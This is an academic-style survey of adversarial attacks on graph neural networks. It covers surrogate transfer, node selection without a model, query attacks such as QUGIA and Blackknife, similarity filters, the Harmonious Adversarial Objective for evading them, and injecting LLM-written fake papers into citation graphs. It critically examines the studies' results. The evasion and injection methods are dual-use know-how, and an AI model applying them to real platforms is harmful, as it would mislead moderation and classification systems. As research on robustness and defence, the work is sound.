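GraphSAGE lost the least accuracy of the eight models, so the results don't show that it is especially easy to attack. AirGNN is still the better choice for a practitioner because it was the most accurate both before and after the attack. Some models may also have been poorly tuned, since GIN reached only 29.6% accuracy on the clean Amazon Photo graph, compared with 91.7% for GAT.

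With two changes per target on PubMed, Nettack left GCN with 28.3% accuracy and SGC with 74.6%. This is difficult to explain by architecture, because SGC is the closer match to Nettack's surrogate and we would expect it to lose more accuracy.

### Depth and the input graph

Wu and colleagues also compared GCNs with two, three and four layers. Attacks transferred better from shallow models to deep ones than in the other direction. The rates from shallow to deep were negative, meaning an attack computed on a two-layer GCN damaged a four-layer GCN more than an attack computed on the four-layer GCN itself. The best possible attack on a model does at least as much damage as any transferred attack with the same budget, so the search on the deeper model must have missed more damaging changes. An attacker may therefore benefit from using a shallow surrogate even when they know the victim is deep.

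They conclude that deeper models resist attacks better if they have enough training data. But in the supporting experiment, they increased the training data along with the depth, and more data also improved accuracy at a fixed depth. When they kept the training data at 10% of Cora, accuracy under attack rose with depth and then fell.

To study the input graph, they generated artificial graphs with communities and varied μ, the share of a node's links that lead to other communities. They found that a GCN trained on a perfectly regular graph (μ = 0) was less robust than one trained on a moderately irregular graph, with the best results at μ = 0.06. But the results are erratic. After Nettack made four changes, accuracy was 14.7% at μ = 0, 10.5% at 0.04 and 93.2% at 0.06. With Metattack at 10%, the regular graph did better than three of the five irregular ones. A small difference in μ is unlikely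 to have such a large effect, so peculiarities of the individual graphs may be responsible. The tests also measure robustness, not transfer, so they don't show which graph an attacker should train a surrogate on.

### Choosing nodes without any model

Ma, Ding and Mei (2020), in *Towards More Practical Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks*, consider an attacker who has no surrogate model, cannot see the victim model's predictions, and can alter only a few nodes. On a social network, for example, someone may control a few bot accounts but is unlikely to get into a celebrity's account.

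In their set-up, the attacker picks at most r nodes, each with no more than m links, and adds the same small vector ε to the features of each. They describe this as access to a subset of nodes, where access means permission to alter them. The attacker still sees the links of the whole graph.

To choose which nodes to alter, an attacker with the victim model's gradients could rank them by how much altering each one raises the loss. Ma and colleagues show that the graph's links alone give roughly the same ranking.

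The argument starts with an L-layer GCN that takes plain means and has no ReLU step. Let M be the matrix whose entry M_ij is 1/d_i if i and j are linked or are the same node, and zero otherwise, where d_i counts i itself as well as its neighbours. Each layer multiplies the features by M and then by trained weights, so the output scores are

H = M^L · X · W

where W is the product of the weight matrices. The effect of node i's features on node j's scores is therefore [M^L]_ji · W. The number [M^L]_ji has another meaning too. If a walker starts at j and at each step either stays put or moves to a neighbour, with equal probability for each option, then [M^L]_ji is the probability of finding the walker at i after L steps.

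ReLU switches off some paths through the network. Ma and colleagues assume, following earlier work, that every path is active with the same probability ρ, which multiplies the expected effect by ρ.

The attacker wants to raise the sum over all nodes j of the highest score for any class minus the score for the correct class. A correctly classified node therefore contributes zero. Let a_j be the gradient of node j's term with respect to its scores. This depends on the victim's predictions and the true labels, which the attacker does not have. Ma and colleagues assume that labels and errors have the same distribution at every node, so a_j has the same expected value a everywhere. To first order, the expected effect of adding ε to node i is then

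ρ · (ε · W · a) · Σ_j [M^L]_ji = C · I_i

C contains everything the attacker doesn't know, but it is the same for every node. If ε does harm on average, C is positive, and the attacker can rank the nodes by I_i, the sum of column i of M^L, which depends only on the links. In the worked example, with one layer and only the target and its two original neighbours, the target's sum is 1/3 + 1/2 + 1/2 = 1.33, and each neighbour's is 1/3 + 1/2 = 0.83. Altering the target therefore has the largest expected effect on the total loss.

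### From higher loss to more errors

Ma and colleagues call this selection rule RWCS, for random walk column sum. When RWCS chose the nodes to alter on CiteSeer, a GCN's loss rose almost linearly with the size of the feature changes, as the theory predicts, but accuracy soon stopped falling. Once a change is large enough for one altered node to flip its neighbours' predictions, altering a second node nearby raises the loss further without causing new errors. Geisler and colleagues observed similar waste with cross-entropy.

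The corrected rule, GC-RWCS, spreads out the selected nodes. For each node j, it marks the 30 nodes with the greatest influence on j according to M^L. It then repeatedly selects the permitted node marked for the most nodes, treats those nodes as misclassified, and stops counting their marks. It also excludes the immediate neighbours of each selected node. For example, if paper P influences papers 1 to 5, Q influences 1 to 4 and R influences 6 to 8, RWCS might choose P and Q, but GC-RWCS chooses P and R.

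The rule uses L = 4 in every experiment, although the GCN has two layers and the other victim, JK-Net, has seven. The JK-Net is the version that concatenates the outputs of its layers. The table gives accuracy in percent after the attacker alters 1% of the nodes. The attacker cannot alter the 10% of nodes that have the most links.

| Nodes chosen by | Cora, GCN | Cora, JK-Net | CiteSeer, GCN | CiteSeer, JK-Net | PubMed, GCN | PubMed, JK-Net |
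|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 85.6 | 86.2 | 75.1 | 72.9 | 85.7 | 85.8 |
| Random choice | 81.3 | 68.8 | 71.3 | 60.8 | 82.0 | 75.9 |
| Most links | 78.2 | 60.7 | 67.5 | 52.5 | 78.9 | 63.4 |
| RWCS | 79.5 | 71.2 | 69.9 | 60.8 | 79.8 | 70.7 |
| GC-RWCS | 78.5 | 52.7 | 65.1 | 46.6 | 77.3 | 62.1 |

GC-RWCS usually did the most damage, although against GCN on Cora it was no better than choosing the permitted nodes with the most links. RWCS, the rule that follows directly from the derivation, did worse than random choice against JK-Net on Cora. With the top 30% of nodes off limits, JK-Net's accuracy was 79.3% under RWCS, 70.7% under random choice and 59.1% under GC-RWCS, so most of the benefit of GC-RWCS comes from spreading the nodes out.

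The experiments used the victim model's gradients to construct ε. Ma and colleagues averaged these gradients over all nodes, took the 2% of features with the largest averages, and changed each in the harmful direction. They argue that a real attacker would know this much from experience with the subject. Every selection rule used the same ε, so the comparison between rules is fair, but the drop from 86.2% to 52.7% also depends on the victim's gradients. On Cora, ε changes 28 word entries by 1 each, which can produce values such as −1 that no record of a paper's words would contain.

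A follow-up, *Adversarial Attack on Graph Neural Networks as An Influence Maximization Problem* (2021), treats node selection as the problem of finding the people who would spread an idea furthest through a network. *GAIM* (2024) instead estimates each node's influence with a linear surrogate, which turns the calculation into a linear programme.

### Queries that return scores

Liu and colleagues' QUGIA attack injects nodes to lower a trained model's accuracy over the whole test set. It learns from the scores the model returns and uses no surrogate.

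The attack starts with test nodes that have many neighbours in the test set, so that each injected node can affect several targets. It links a new node to one of these targets and to some of the target's neighbours, then copies the target's features to the new node. Finally, it picks a fixed number K of the copied feature entries and changes low values to the permitted maximum and high values to the permitted minimum.

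Next, QUGIA queries the victim with the altered graph and computes a margin loss from the scores of the target and its neighbours. It keeps the new features if the loss has improved and otherwise restores the previous ones. It also keeps a record for each feature entry to decide which entries to try next. Early rounds try more new entries, and later rounds mostly reuse entries from the current best set. The process ends when the target and its neighbours are all misclassified or after T rounds, and QUGIA then moves on to the next injected node.

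The published attack computes the margin using the true labels of the test nodes. An attacker without these labels could use the victim's predictions on the clean graph instead.

Liu and colleagues tested QUGIA on six datasets and reported test accuracy, averaged over GCN, GAT and APPNP for undefended models. The figures are too high to be ordinary accuracy. On Cora, for example, accuracy under one rival attack was 98.8%, well above what a GCN achieves on the clean graph. The figures probably cover only nodes that the victim classified correctly before the attack, in which case subtracting them from 100% gives the misclassification rate.

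On this reading, QUGIA caused a misclassification rate of 18.5% on Cora and 22.2% on OGB-arXiv when it injected new nodes equal to 5% of the original graph. The best competing surrogate-based attacks reached 10.2% and 11.9%. G2A2C, an earlier query attack that uses reinforcement learning, reached 4.7% and 9.7% with the same maximum number of queries per injected node. When the injected nodes equaled 1% of the graph, QUGIA's rate on Cora was only 4.4%, compared with 2.7% for the best competing attack.

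The rival attacks used a surrogate with the victim's architecture, while QUGIA had access to the victim's scores. QUGIA's lead therefore shows that scores can help an attacker more than knowing the architecture, but not that QUGIA makes better use of the same information.

### Queries that return only a label

*Blackknife* (Gao, Ren and colleagues, 2026) gives the attacker much less information. The victim model returns only hard labels, and the attacker may make fewer than ten queries per target. *Hard Label Black Box Node Injection Attack on Graph Neural Network* (Zhou, Dong and colleagues, 2023) had already attempted node injection with hard labels, but on datasets where the model classifies whole graphs.

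Blackknife attacks heterogeneous graphs, which have several types of node or link. In the IMDB dataset, for example, a film has links to its actors and director, and the victim model predicts the film's genre. The attacker changes the film's links after the victim model has been trained.

Blackknife combines transfer with querying. For each target, the attacker sees the immediate neighbours and the 5% of nodes nearest to them. Blackknife pools the immediate neighbourhoods of all the targets and trains one surrogate on them. It then uses the surrogate to optimise fractional link changes, as PGD does. Every deletion must come with an addition of the same kind, so a film that loses an actor gains another. Finally, Blackknife samples a concrete set of changes from the fractional ones and queries the victim model for the target's label. If the label is still correct, it samples another set and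 queries again.

The local view still covers a considerable part of the graph, because it includes the neighbourhoods of all the targets, which are a random 10% of the papers, films or authors. The surrogate also trains on the targets' true labels.

With a budget of three link changes, Blackknife succeeded on 53% to 70% of targets in ACM, a network of papers, across five victim models. On DBLP, where the targets are authors, it succeeded on 80% to 90%. Gao and colleagues give the DBLP rate for one model, HAN, as 89.5% in their table but 85.0% in their text. On IMDB, the rate was 94% to 98% for four models but only 22.7% for the fifth, RE-GNN. If deletions and additions count separately toward the budget, the rule that they must balance allows only one swap, which would make these rates remarkable.

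Hard labels show whether a candidate attack succeeded, but not how close a failed one came. Blackknife can therefore use them only to check a short list of candidates, though this can help a lot. If each candidate had an independent 20% chance of success, at least one of nine would succeed 1 − 0.8⁹ ≈ 87% of the time. Real candidates from the same surrogate are similar, so the gain would be smaller.

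A fair comparison would therefore give the surrogate-based rivals the same number of attempts, and Gao and colleagues don't mention doing so. They also don't report how the success rate grows with the number of queries, which would show how much of it comes from the surrogate and how much from the retries. One rival, HGAttack, had a success rate of zero or almost zero against four of the five models on every dataset. Either its attacks hardly transfer or something in the set-up didn't suit it, so beating it is weak evidence that the new attack is strong. These results come from the first version of the paper. The current version's title describes the attack as "query-free".

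### Would a rate limit or a fee stop these attacks?

Neither Liu and colleagues nor Gao and colleagues tested a rate limit or a fee, but the number of queries an attack needs gives some idea of their effect. Blackknife needs at most nine per target, so at one cent per query, an attack on one film would cost at most nine cents, and a limit of 100 queries a day would not delay it.

QUGIA may need up to T queries for every node it injects. The paper's main text doesn't give a value for T, but if it were 100, injecting 135 papers into Cora (5% of the graph) could take 13,500 queries. A fee of one cent per query would total $135, which many attackers could afford, but a limit of 100 queries a day would make the attack take 135 days. Returning labels without scores would stop QUGIA in its published form, but not Blackknife. None of these measures affects a pure transfer attack or GC-RWCS, which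 make no queries.

The price of a query may matter less than the work needed to make one. Both attacks ask the victim to classify an altered graph, which is easy if the service accepts uploaded graphs. But if a platform classifies accounts in its own network, the attacker has to make real changes to that network for each attempt, then wait for the model to process them. Failed attempts would leave traces that the platform could notice. An experiment that counts only queries does not measure this effort or the risk of detection.

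### What each attack assumes

The table lists what each attack used in the experiments described above. "Labels" means true labels, and "scores" means the victim's scores for each class.

| Attack | Graph | Features | Labels | Architecture | Scores | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metattack, transferred (Wu and colleagues) | All links | All | Training nodes | Not needed; source and target may differ | No | None |
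| Surrogate-based injection (as run by Liu and colleagues) | All links | All | Training nodes | Same as the victim's | No | None |
| GC-RWCS (Ma and colleagues) | All links | None to choose nodes; ε uses the victim's average gradients | None to choose nodes; used for ε | Not needed to choose nodes | No | None |
| QUGIA (Liu and colleagues) | All links | All | Test nodes | Not needed | Yes | Up to T per injected node |
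| Blackknife (Gao and colleagues) | Targets' neighbours and the 5% of nodes nearest to them | Visible nodes | Targets | Not needed | No, hard labels only | Fewer than 10 per target |

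## When a change to a graph goes unnoticed

An attack on an image classifier usually changes each pixel only slightly, so a person comparing the original and altered images sees almost no difference and would give both the same label. Nobody can check a graph of thousands of papers and citations this way, so researchers have proposed other tests. Some check whether the altered graph still looks normal, and others check whether the correct answer is still the same. A small change to an image usually passes both kinds of test, but a small change to a graph may pass only one.

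### Counting edges

The most common substitute for measuring whether a change goes unnoticed is the budget, a limit on the number of changed edges. Mujkanovic and colleagues use only this limit, as do many of the attacks and defences they compare with.

Limiting the number of changed edges prevents wholesale rewiring of a graph, but it can still allow large changes around a single node. The average paper in Cora has four links, so a budget of five is enough to delete them all and add a link to a paper on another topic. Gosch, Sturm and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning*, point out that most nodes in real graphs have few links, so even small budgets can cut many of them off from their original neighbours. A global budget of 5% allows 263 changes in their version of Cora, and the attacker can concentrate these on a few papers. The limit also applies regardless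 of which papers a link connects, so it allows the implausible citations from medical to linguistics papers mentioned earlier.

### Matching the degree distribution

Nettack's second condition assumes that the number of links per node follows a power law, in which most nodes have few links and a few have very many. The altered graph must fit nearly the same law as the original. This would rule out an attack that gave hundreds of obscure papers several new links each.

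The test does not measure which nodes the links connect. Suppose two biology papers cite each other and so do two linguistics papers. If an attacker swaps the endpoints of these links, each biology paper is linked to a linguistics paper, but all four papers still have one link each. Gosch and colleagues show that repeating this swap can turn a homophilic graph into a heterophilic one without changing any node's degree. If the swapped endpoints have equal degree, the swap also preserves degree assortativity, a related measure of whether nodes tend to link to others with a similar number of links.

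Mujkanovic and colleagues left the degree test out of their attacks for three reasons. The degree distribution is only one of many properties that could distinguish two graphs, its connection to the labels of individual nodes is unclear, and enforcing the test hardly weakened attacks in the Metattack experiments. They regard the test as a weak additional defence. Chen and colleagues add that shuffling the features among the nodes could change the graph's meaning entirely without affecting the test result.

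### Similarity between neighbours

Chen and colleagues proposed a measure that takes features into account. They call it node-centric homophily, and it compares a node's features with the combined features of its neighbours:

h_u = cos(r_u, x_u),  where r_u = Σ over neighbours j of x_j / √(d_j·d_u)

Here x_u is the feature vector of node u, d is a node's degree, and cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. The usual definitions of homophily compare labels, but the attacker doesn't know all the labels. Chen and colleagues also considered measuring the similarity of each linked pair separately, but they preferred the node-centred version because it weights neighbours by degree, as a GCN does.

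Modification attacks hardly changed the distribution of this measure across nodes. Injection attacks added a conspicuous group of nodes with much lower values than any in the original graph.

The attack's objective makes the injected node less similar to its target, because the features that would make them similar also support the correct prediction. In an idealised example with three topics, each paper's features are 1 for its own topic and −0.5 for the other two. The target is on the first topic, with features (1, −0.5, −0.5), and the injected node starts as a copy of a paper on the second, (−0.5, 1, −0.5). Their cosine similarity is −0.5. To raise the target's loss, the attacker lowers the injected node's entry for the first topic by 0.5 and raises the other two by 0.5. Its features become (−1, 1.5, 0), and the similarity drops to −0.79.

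Chen and colleagues prove that the similarity never rises during this optimisation, assuming the same kind of idealised features. They write out the proof only for two topics, where a copy of a paper on the other topic already has a similarity of −1, so its similarity cannot fall further. The three-topic example is therefore a better illustration. Real features do not fit this idealisation as neatly, so the evidence for real graphs comes from the plotted distributions.

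### Cutting dissimilar links

A defender can exploit this dissimilarity by ignoring links between nodes with very different features. GNNGuard, which Zhang and Zitnik published in 2020, computes the cosine similarity of linked nodes before each layer combines information from neighbours, and filters out links whose similarity is too low. It also smooths the similarities from one layer to the next. Another defence, Jaccard-GCN, filters links once, before training, by removing those between papers that share too small a proportion of their words.

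In the earlier example, two fake papers at −1 lowered the target's mean from 0.4 to −0.16. If a filter cuts both links, the mean returns to 0.4 and the attack has no effect.

The released version of GNNGuard needs resources that grow with the square of the number of nodes, so Chen and colleagues wrote Efficient GCNGuard (EGuard), which cuts links on the same principle with less computation. They also proved, under idealised assumptions, that a filter can reverse injection's advantage over modification. If the filter cuts every link whose similarity is no higher than the lowest found in the clean graph, an injection attack built from added edges does no more damage than adding those edges directly.

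The results on real data were similar. On Cora, the injection attack TDGIA lowered the accuracy of the best similarity-based defence only from 85.7% to 83.4%. These defences depend on homophily, though, so filtering by similarity may cut legitimate links in a heterophilic graph.

### The Harmonious Adversarial Objective

Chen and colleagues concluded that an attack should preserve the graph's distribution of homophily values, and they call a change "homophily unnoticeable" if it shifts that distribution by no more than a set limit. Deleting the injected links that break the limit doesn't work, because an ordinary injection attack makes its nodes so unlike their neighbors that every injected link would be deleted.

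But h_u changes smoothly with the features, so the attacker can optimise it together with the damage. The Harmonious Adversarial Objective (HAO) is to minimise

L_atk(G′) − λ · C(G′),  where C(G′) is the mean of h_w over the injected nodes w

L_atk is the original attack loss, which is lower when the attack does more damage. λ sets how much weight similarity gets. HAO only affects the search for the altered graph, and the evaluation still measures the damage in the usual way.

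A node can resemble its target and still do harm because the model does not use every feature equally. Suppose a paper has three feature entries and the model scores it by the first alone. The target is (1, 2, 2). An injected paper with features (−1, 0, 0) has a score of −1 and a similarity to the target of −0.33, so a filter that cuts links with similarity below zero would remove its link. One with features (−1, 2, 2) also has a score of −1, but its similarity is 0.78, so the filter would keep its link. HAO ranks the second paper higher for any positive λ.

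If λ is too large, minimizing HAO no longer produces a harmful attack. When the attack loss is the injected paper's score, the harmful paper (−1, 2, 2) has an objective value of −1 − 0.78λ, and an exact copy of the target has 1 − λ. Once λ exceeds 9, the harmless copy has the lower value, so the attacker chooses it.

Chen and colleagues tested HAO on six datasets and 38 models, which ranged from undefended GNNs to combinations of several defences. They added HAO to five injection attacks and computed every attack using a three-layer GCN as the surrogate. For each group of defences, they report the accuracy of the model that best withstood the attack. The table gives these accuracies for TDGIA, in percent. "Filters" are similarity-based defences such as EGuard, and "strongest" is the group of most robust models, which add techniques such as layer normalisation and adversarial training. The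 attacks on Reddit and the citation network Aminer were targeted, and the others were global.

| Dataset | Filters, no attack | Filters, TDGIA | Filters, TDGIA + HAO | Strongest, no attack | Strongest, TDGIA | Strongest, TDGIA + HAO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 85.7 | 83.4 | 57.0 | 87.3 | 85.7 | 79.5 |
| CiteSeer | 74.9 | 74.8 | 60.9 | 75.9 | 75.3 | 72.5 |
| Amazon Computers | 93.2 | 88.3 | 74.8 | 93.3 | 91.4 | 90.4 |
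| OGB-arXiv | 70.8 | 64.5 | 49.4 | 71.4 | 71.0 | 63.6 |
| Aminer | 62.8 | 51.3 | 25.8 | 67.0 | 54.8 | 29.9 |
| Reddit | 94.1 | 92.2 | 78.2 | 97.1 | 93.6 | 88.7 |

HAO greatly weakened the filters. On Cora, a plain neural network that ignored the links reached 61.8%, and even the best filter did worse than that under HAO. The strongest defences held up much better on most datasets, but not on Aminer.

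The gain is smaller when averaged over all the models. With TDGIA on Cora, HAO lowered average accuracy by only 1.6 percentage points, from 66.9% to 65.2%, compared with 26 points against the best filter. Chen and colleagues give averages for five attacks in six experiments, and HAO helped in 29 of these 30 cases and made no difference in the other. An attacker who knows that the victim has no filter would do better without HAO, which does less damage in order to keep the nodes similar.

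Liu and colleagues measured how much HAO weakens attacks on GCN, GAT and APPNP. If their accuracy figures are read as before, TDGIA misled the undefended models on 5.3% of CiteSeer nodes without HAO and 1.5% with it, when the injected nodes equaled 5% of the graph.

### Why word counts make HAO harder

Liu and colleagues also found in 2025 that HAO preserves homophily less well when features are discrete, as in a bag of words. They suggest this is because HAO relies on the surrogate's gradients. As with links, an attacker can only add or remove a whole word, but the gradient is accurate only for small changes.

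They based this finding on plots of neighbour similarity for the original Cora and a version of CiteSeer with continuous features, using one random seed. These graphs differ in more than their feature type, but the accuracy results allow a closer comparison because they include both versions of Cora. With HAO, the attack ATDGIA misled defended models on 9.2% of nodes in the discrete version and 18.1% in the continuous one. For TDGIA, the rates were 9.1% and 9.8%, so the size of the effect depends heavily on the attack.

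QUGIA, which starts from a copy of the target's features, did about as much damage on Cora with a filter (18.2% of nodes) as without one (18.5%). Starting from a copy therefore seems to get past these filters without a similarity term, and it also works with discrete features.

### When the right answer changes

All the tests so far check whether the graph looks normal. Gosch and colleagues instead check whether the target still belongs to the same class. For example, if an attacker replaces all of a user's friends and the model changes its prediction, the new prediction may be correct given the new connections.

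Real graphs rarely allow a direct check, so Gosch and colleagues generated artificial ones with a contextual stochastic block model. Each node gets one of two classes by a coin flip, and its features come from a bell-shaped distribution around the mean for its class. It links to each node of its own class with probability p and to each node of the other class with probability q. Because these rules are known exactly, one can compute the most probable class of any node from its features, its links and the classes of the other nodes. A classifier that always picks this class is called the Bayes classifier, and no other classifier can do better on average.

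They set p = 0.63% and q = 0.15%, which gives a node about 3.2 links within its class and 0.7 to the other, as in Cora. If the classes are equally large, the log-odds that a node belongs to its original class are

(evidence from features) + 1.44 · (same-class links − other-class links)

where 1.44 is ln[ p(1 − q) / (q(1 − p)) ]. The strength of the features depends on K, the distance between the two class means in standard deviations. A node whose features lie exactly at its class mean contributes K²/2.

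Such a node with K = 1, three links within its class and one to the other has log-odds of 0.5 + 1.44 · 2 = 3.38, so it belongs to its original class with a probability of 97%. Each new link to the other class subtracts 1.44. Two new links reduce the log-odds to 0.50 and the probability to 62%. A third reduces the log-odds to −0.94, which makes the other class more likely. A budget equal to the node's degree would have allowed four new links. With K = 5, the features alone would contribute 12.5 to the log-odds, and it would take 11 new links to make the other class more likely.

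For each value of K, Gosch and colleagues did this calculation for 1,000 test nodes on each of ten graphs. The table shows how often the best answer changed when the attacker used the whole budget to add links to the other class. All figures except K are percentages.

| K | Best accuracy, features only | Best accuracy, with links | Answer changed: 1 link | 3 links | Links = degree | Links = degree + 2 |
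|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 59.0 | 90.3 | 11.2 | 53.8 | 60.0 | 100 |
| 1 | 68.4 | 91.7 | 9.1 | 46.8 | 55.4 | 99.4 |
| 2 | 83.4 | 94.7 | 4.4 | 28.8 | 39.6 | 80.5 |
| 3 | 92.6 | 97.4 | 1.9 | 14.3 | 21.9 | 51.7 |
| 5 | 99.3 | 99.8 | 0.2 | 1.7 | 3.2 | 9.1 |

Budgets of this size are common in the literature. When links matter for the prediction, many of the "successful" attacks they allow would also have changed a perfect classifier's output.

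Neighbour similarity does not reliably detect such changes. Gosch and colleagues argue informally that in a large graph, an attacker can usually find nodes of the other class with features like the target's. Linking the target to a few of these nodes changes the best answer but barely affects node-centric homophily.

### Robustness beyond the right answer

A model can also fail by keeping its prediction when a change to the graph should alter it. Gosch and colleagues call this over-robustness. Both adversarial and over-robust examples start from a graph on which the model's prediction agrees with the Bayes classifier's. The altered graph is an adversarial example if only the model's prediction changes, and an over-robust example if only the Bayes classifier's prediction changes.

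In the example with K = 1, the best answer changes when the third link is added. A model that keeps its original prediction through all four new links looks perfectly robust in a conventional test, but that prediction is still the best answer only for the first two, so half of the model's measured robustness is over-robustness.

Gosch and colleagues calculated this share for several models, with attack budgets equal to each target's degree. For a GCN at K = 0.5, the share was 30.3% under a weak attack that links the target to the most similar nodes of the other class. It was 11.4% under Nettack, because a stronger attack more often flips the prediction before the best answer changes. Combining the GCN with label propagation, which spreads the known labels along the links, lowered the share under the weak attack to 20.9% without reducing accuracy on unaltered graphs.

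A defence can improve its score by making the model rely less on the graph, since a network that ignores links altogether withstands every change to them. Gosch and colleagues found that excluding over-robustness from the evaluation could change the ranking of models considerably under weak attacks but changed it little under strong ones.

### From artificial graphs to real ones

On Cora-ML, Gosch and colleagues linked each target paper to similar papers from a single wrong class until a GCN changed its prediction. Targets that started with one link needed a median of more than ten added links. They suspect that the GCN is over-robust on the papers whose predictions were hardest to change, but they can't confirm it because nobody knows the rules that generated Cora-ML.

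The artificial graphs have only two classes, and their links are independent of one another once the classes are fixed. Gosch and colleagues also tested a second type of artificial graph with a more realistic spread of degrees, but it also has only two classes. Their analysis covers changes to the target's links, not injected nodes. An injected node has no true class, so the formula above does not determine how much a link to it should count.

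The best guess about a node's class can also differ from its true class. In the block model, a node receives its class before any links, so adding links later changes only what an observer should conclude. A fraudster with ten new honest friends is still a fraudster, and the platform still wants to catch them. The artificial graphs show that sometimes no classifier could do so from the altered data alone. Likewise, a medical paper remains medical whatever cites it, and a person can tell by reading the abstract. The abstract is better evidence than the short feature vector given to a model, so a change that misleads even the best possible model may not mislead a reader.

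### Would a person notice?

Chen and colleagues suggest that similarity filters can serve as "external examiners" of whether an attack is unnoticeable. Their experiments show that HAO gets past such filters, but the study involved no human subjects, so it gives no direct evidence of what a curator or moderator would notice.

A filter and a curator can disagree in both directions. A filter may remove a medical paper's citation of a linguistics paper even when a curator would accept it at once, for example in a study of speech after a stroke. A curator may also reject something that a filter accepts. HAO rewards similarity without an upper limit, and QUGIA starts from an exact copy of the target's features. A near-copy easily passes the filter, but a person might suspect plagiarism or a duplicate account. A feature vector can also pass the filter even if no readable text would produce it.

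People can use evidence that these filters don't use, such as dates, authors and text. An attack that increases the number of nodes in Cora by 5% adds 135 papers. Each link may look normal, but a curator would probably ask why so many papers arrived together and cited the same few targets.

Where moderators review only the accounts that software has flagged, an attack that evades the software also goes unnoticed by the moderators. Evading the software doesn't guarantee this where people review a random sample or act on complaints from users.

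A direct test would mix injected and real nodes, show reviewers the text, links and dates they would have at work, and compare the share of each that they flag. Both figures are needed because reviewers who flagged 30% of the injected papers and 28% of the real ones would hardly have noticed the attack.

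## Injecting readable text instead of feature vectors

To add a fake paper to a citation network, an attacker has to write its text. A text encoder then turns that text into a feature vector, or embedding, which the GNN takes as input. Most injection attacks are embedding-level attacks, which compute a harmful vector and insert it directly into the feature matrix, even on graphs such as Cora whose nodes are texts. A text-level attack inserts text, which the victim's own encoder then converts into a vector.

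*Intruding with Words* (Lei, Hu et al., 2024) raises three objections to embedding-level attacks on text-attributed graphs (graphs whose nodes carry text). First, an attacker can upload documents to a public site but rarely has access to the vectors that someone else computes from them. Second, an optimised vector may not correspond to any readable text, so the measured damage may be impossible to cause by writing text. Third, encoders differ, so a bag of words gives mostly zeros, while a pre-trained language model gives a dense vector with few or no zeros. A simple check will expose a dense vector inserted where the victim uses word counts.

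Later results support the third objection, although it only matters if the attacker can insert vectors at all. Layer normalisation, one of the strongest defences in Chen and colleagues' tests, protected models less well against text-level attacks than against earlier attacks that inserted vectors directly. Lei and colleagues attribute this to the abnormal lengths of the inserted vectors, which the defence exploited. Vectors computed from real text have normal lengths.

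The study introduces three text-level attacks and tests them in an inductive evasion set-up. The attacker sees the whole graph and every label except those of the test papers, but not the victim model. On Cora, the attacker may add 60 papers with up to 20 links each. Each attack has five versions, which differ in how they choose the links. The victim is a three-layer GCN, and each figure is an average over ten runs.

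The victim model's accuracy on clean data was 87.19% with GTR, a pre-trained language model that encodes text as unit-length vectors. The best embedding-level attack reduced it to 31.14%. That result varied by only 0.05 points between runs, which suggests that the attacked model gave almost every paper the same label.

### Turning vectors back into text

The inversion-based attack, ITGIA, runs an embedding-level attack and then uses Vec2Text to find text that matches the resulting vectors. Vec2Text reconstructs a text from its embedding through repeated corrections. It had recovered 66% of texts in a test where they averaged 16 tokens (words or parts of words), but those embeddings came from real texts. ITGIA rescales its vectors to length 1 after every gradient step, because the embedding model, GTR, only produces vectors of that length. It then runs 20 rounds of correction.

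Most vectors of length 1 still don't correspond to any sensible text. On Cora, the vectors the attack computed had an average cosine similarity of only 0.14 with the vectors of the recovered texts. One recovered text contains the words "some of the relays of the past few years: Trumpet Jam's sinus". Inserting such texts reduced accuracy to 71.35% at best, while inserting the vectors directly could reduce it to 31.14%.

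The attack works better with the Harmonious Adversarial Objective (HAO), which rewards similarity between an injected paper and its neighbours. This keeps the vectors closer to those of real papers, so they are easier to express as text. The average similarity after inversion rose to 0.67, and accuracy fell to 65.67%. But HAO also makes the vectors themselves less harmful, so increasing its weight can weaken the attack. With one way of choosing links, accuracy was 71.35% without HAO, 65.77% at the default weight, 67.83% at three times that weight and 77.28% at five times.

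The texts remained hard to read. To measure this, Lei and colleagues used GPT-2, an older language model, to compute perplexity, which is the exponential of the average negative log-probability the model assigns to each token. A perplexity of 100 means that each token was, on average, as hard to predict as a choice among 100 equally likely ones. Real Cora texts averaged 110, while ITGIA's texts averaged 624 without HAO and 547 with it.

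### Asking a language model for a harmful paper

VTGIA, the "vanilla" attack, asks GPT-3.5 to write the fake papers and then chooses their links. Lei and colleagues tried three prompts:

- a paper unlike the neighbours that an embedding-level attack would give it
- a paper outside all the topics in the dataset
- a paper that could belong to every topic at once

The second prompt produced a fluent abstract titled "Exploring the Influence of Martial Arts on Japanese History". Perplexity averaged between 14 and 21 for the three prompts, but accuracy on Cora never fell below 80.78%.

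The worked example from the first section suggests one reason, which is that an off-topic paper may score near zero instead of −1. Adding one such paper lowers the target's mean from 0.4 to 1.2/4 = 0.3, and adding a second lowers it to 0.24. More such papers would shrink the mean further but not make it negative. To flip a prediction, a fake paper has to resemble a wrong topic in the features the model relies on, and the prompts given to GPT-3.5 don't specify those features.

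### Choosing the words first

WTGIA, the word-frequency-based attack, decides which words a paper should contain before anyone writes it. Its encoder is a bag of words with a vocabulary of 500. The attack has three steps:

1. Start each fake paper with a vector of zeros. Use the gradient of a surrogate model to switch on the most damaging words, up to a set limit.
2. Ask a language model for a title and abstract that contain the chosen words, with a length limit based on real papers (about 300 words for Cora).
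3. Check which chosen words are missing and ask for a correction. After three rounds, keep the version that contains the most.

The text should contain none of the other vocabulary words, because each one changes a zero in the vector to a one. Lei and colleagues ran the open model Llama 3 themselves, so they could suppress these words during generation. They could not do this with GPT-3.5, and only told it which words to include.

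By default, the limit is about 30 words, or 6% of the vocabulary, which is the average for real papers. Llama included 93% of the chosen words. Its texts reduced accuracy on Cora from 86.48% to 47.11%, averaged over the five ways of choosing links. Inserting the chosen vectors directly reduced it to 46.48%, so turning them into text weakened the attack by less than one percentage point.

The table gives the lowest accuracy that each attack reached on Cora across the five ways of choosing links, with the default word limit for WTGIA and the default weight for HAO.

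| Attack | Victim's encoder | Clean accuracy (%) | Lowest accuracy after attack (%) | Perplexity of text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best embedding-level attack | GTR | 87.19 | 31.14 | No text |
| ITGIA | GTR | 87.19 | 71.35 | 624 |
| ITGIA with HAO | GTR | 87.19 | 65.67 | 547 |
| VTGIA, "every topic" prompt | GTR | 87.19 | 80.78 | 21 |
| WTGIA, written by Llama | Bag of words | 86.48 | 35.33 | 90 |

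WTGIA came close to the best embedding-level attack, but against a victim with a different encoder.

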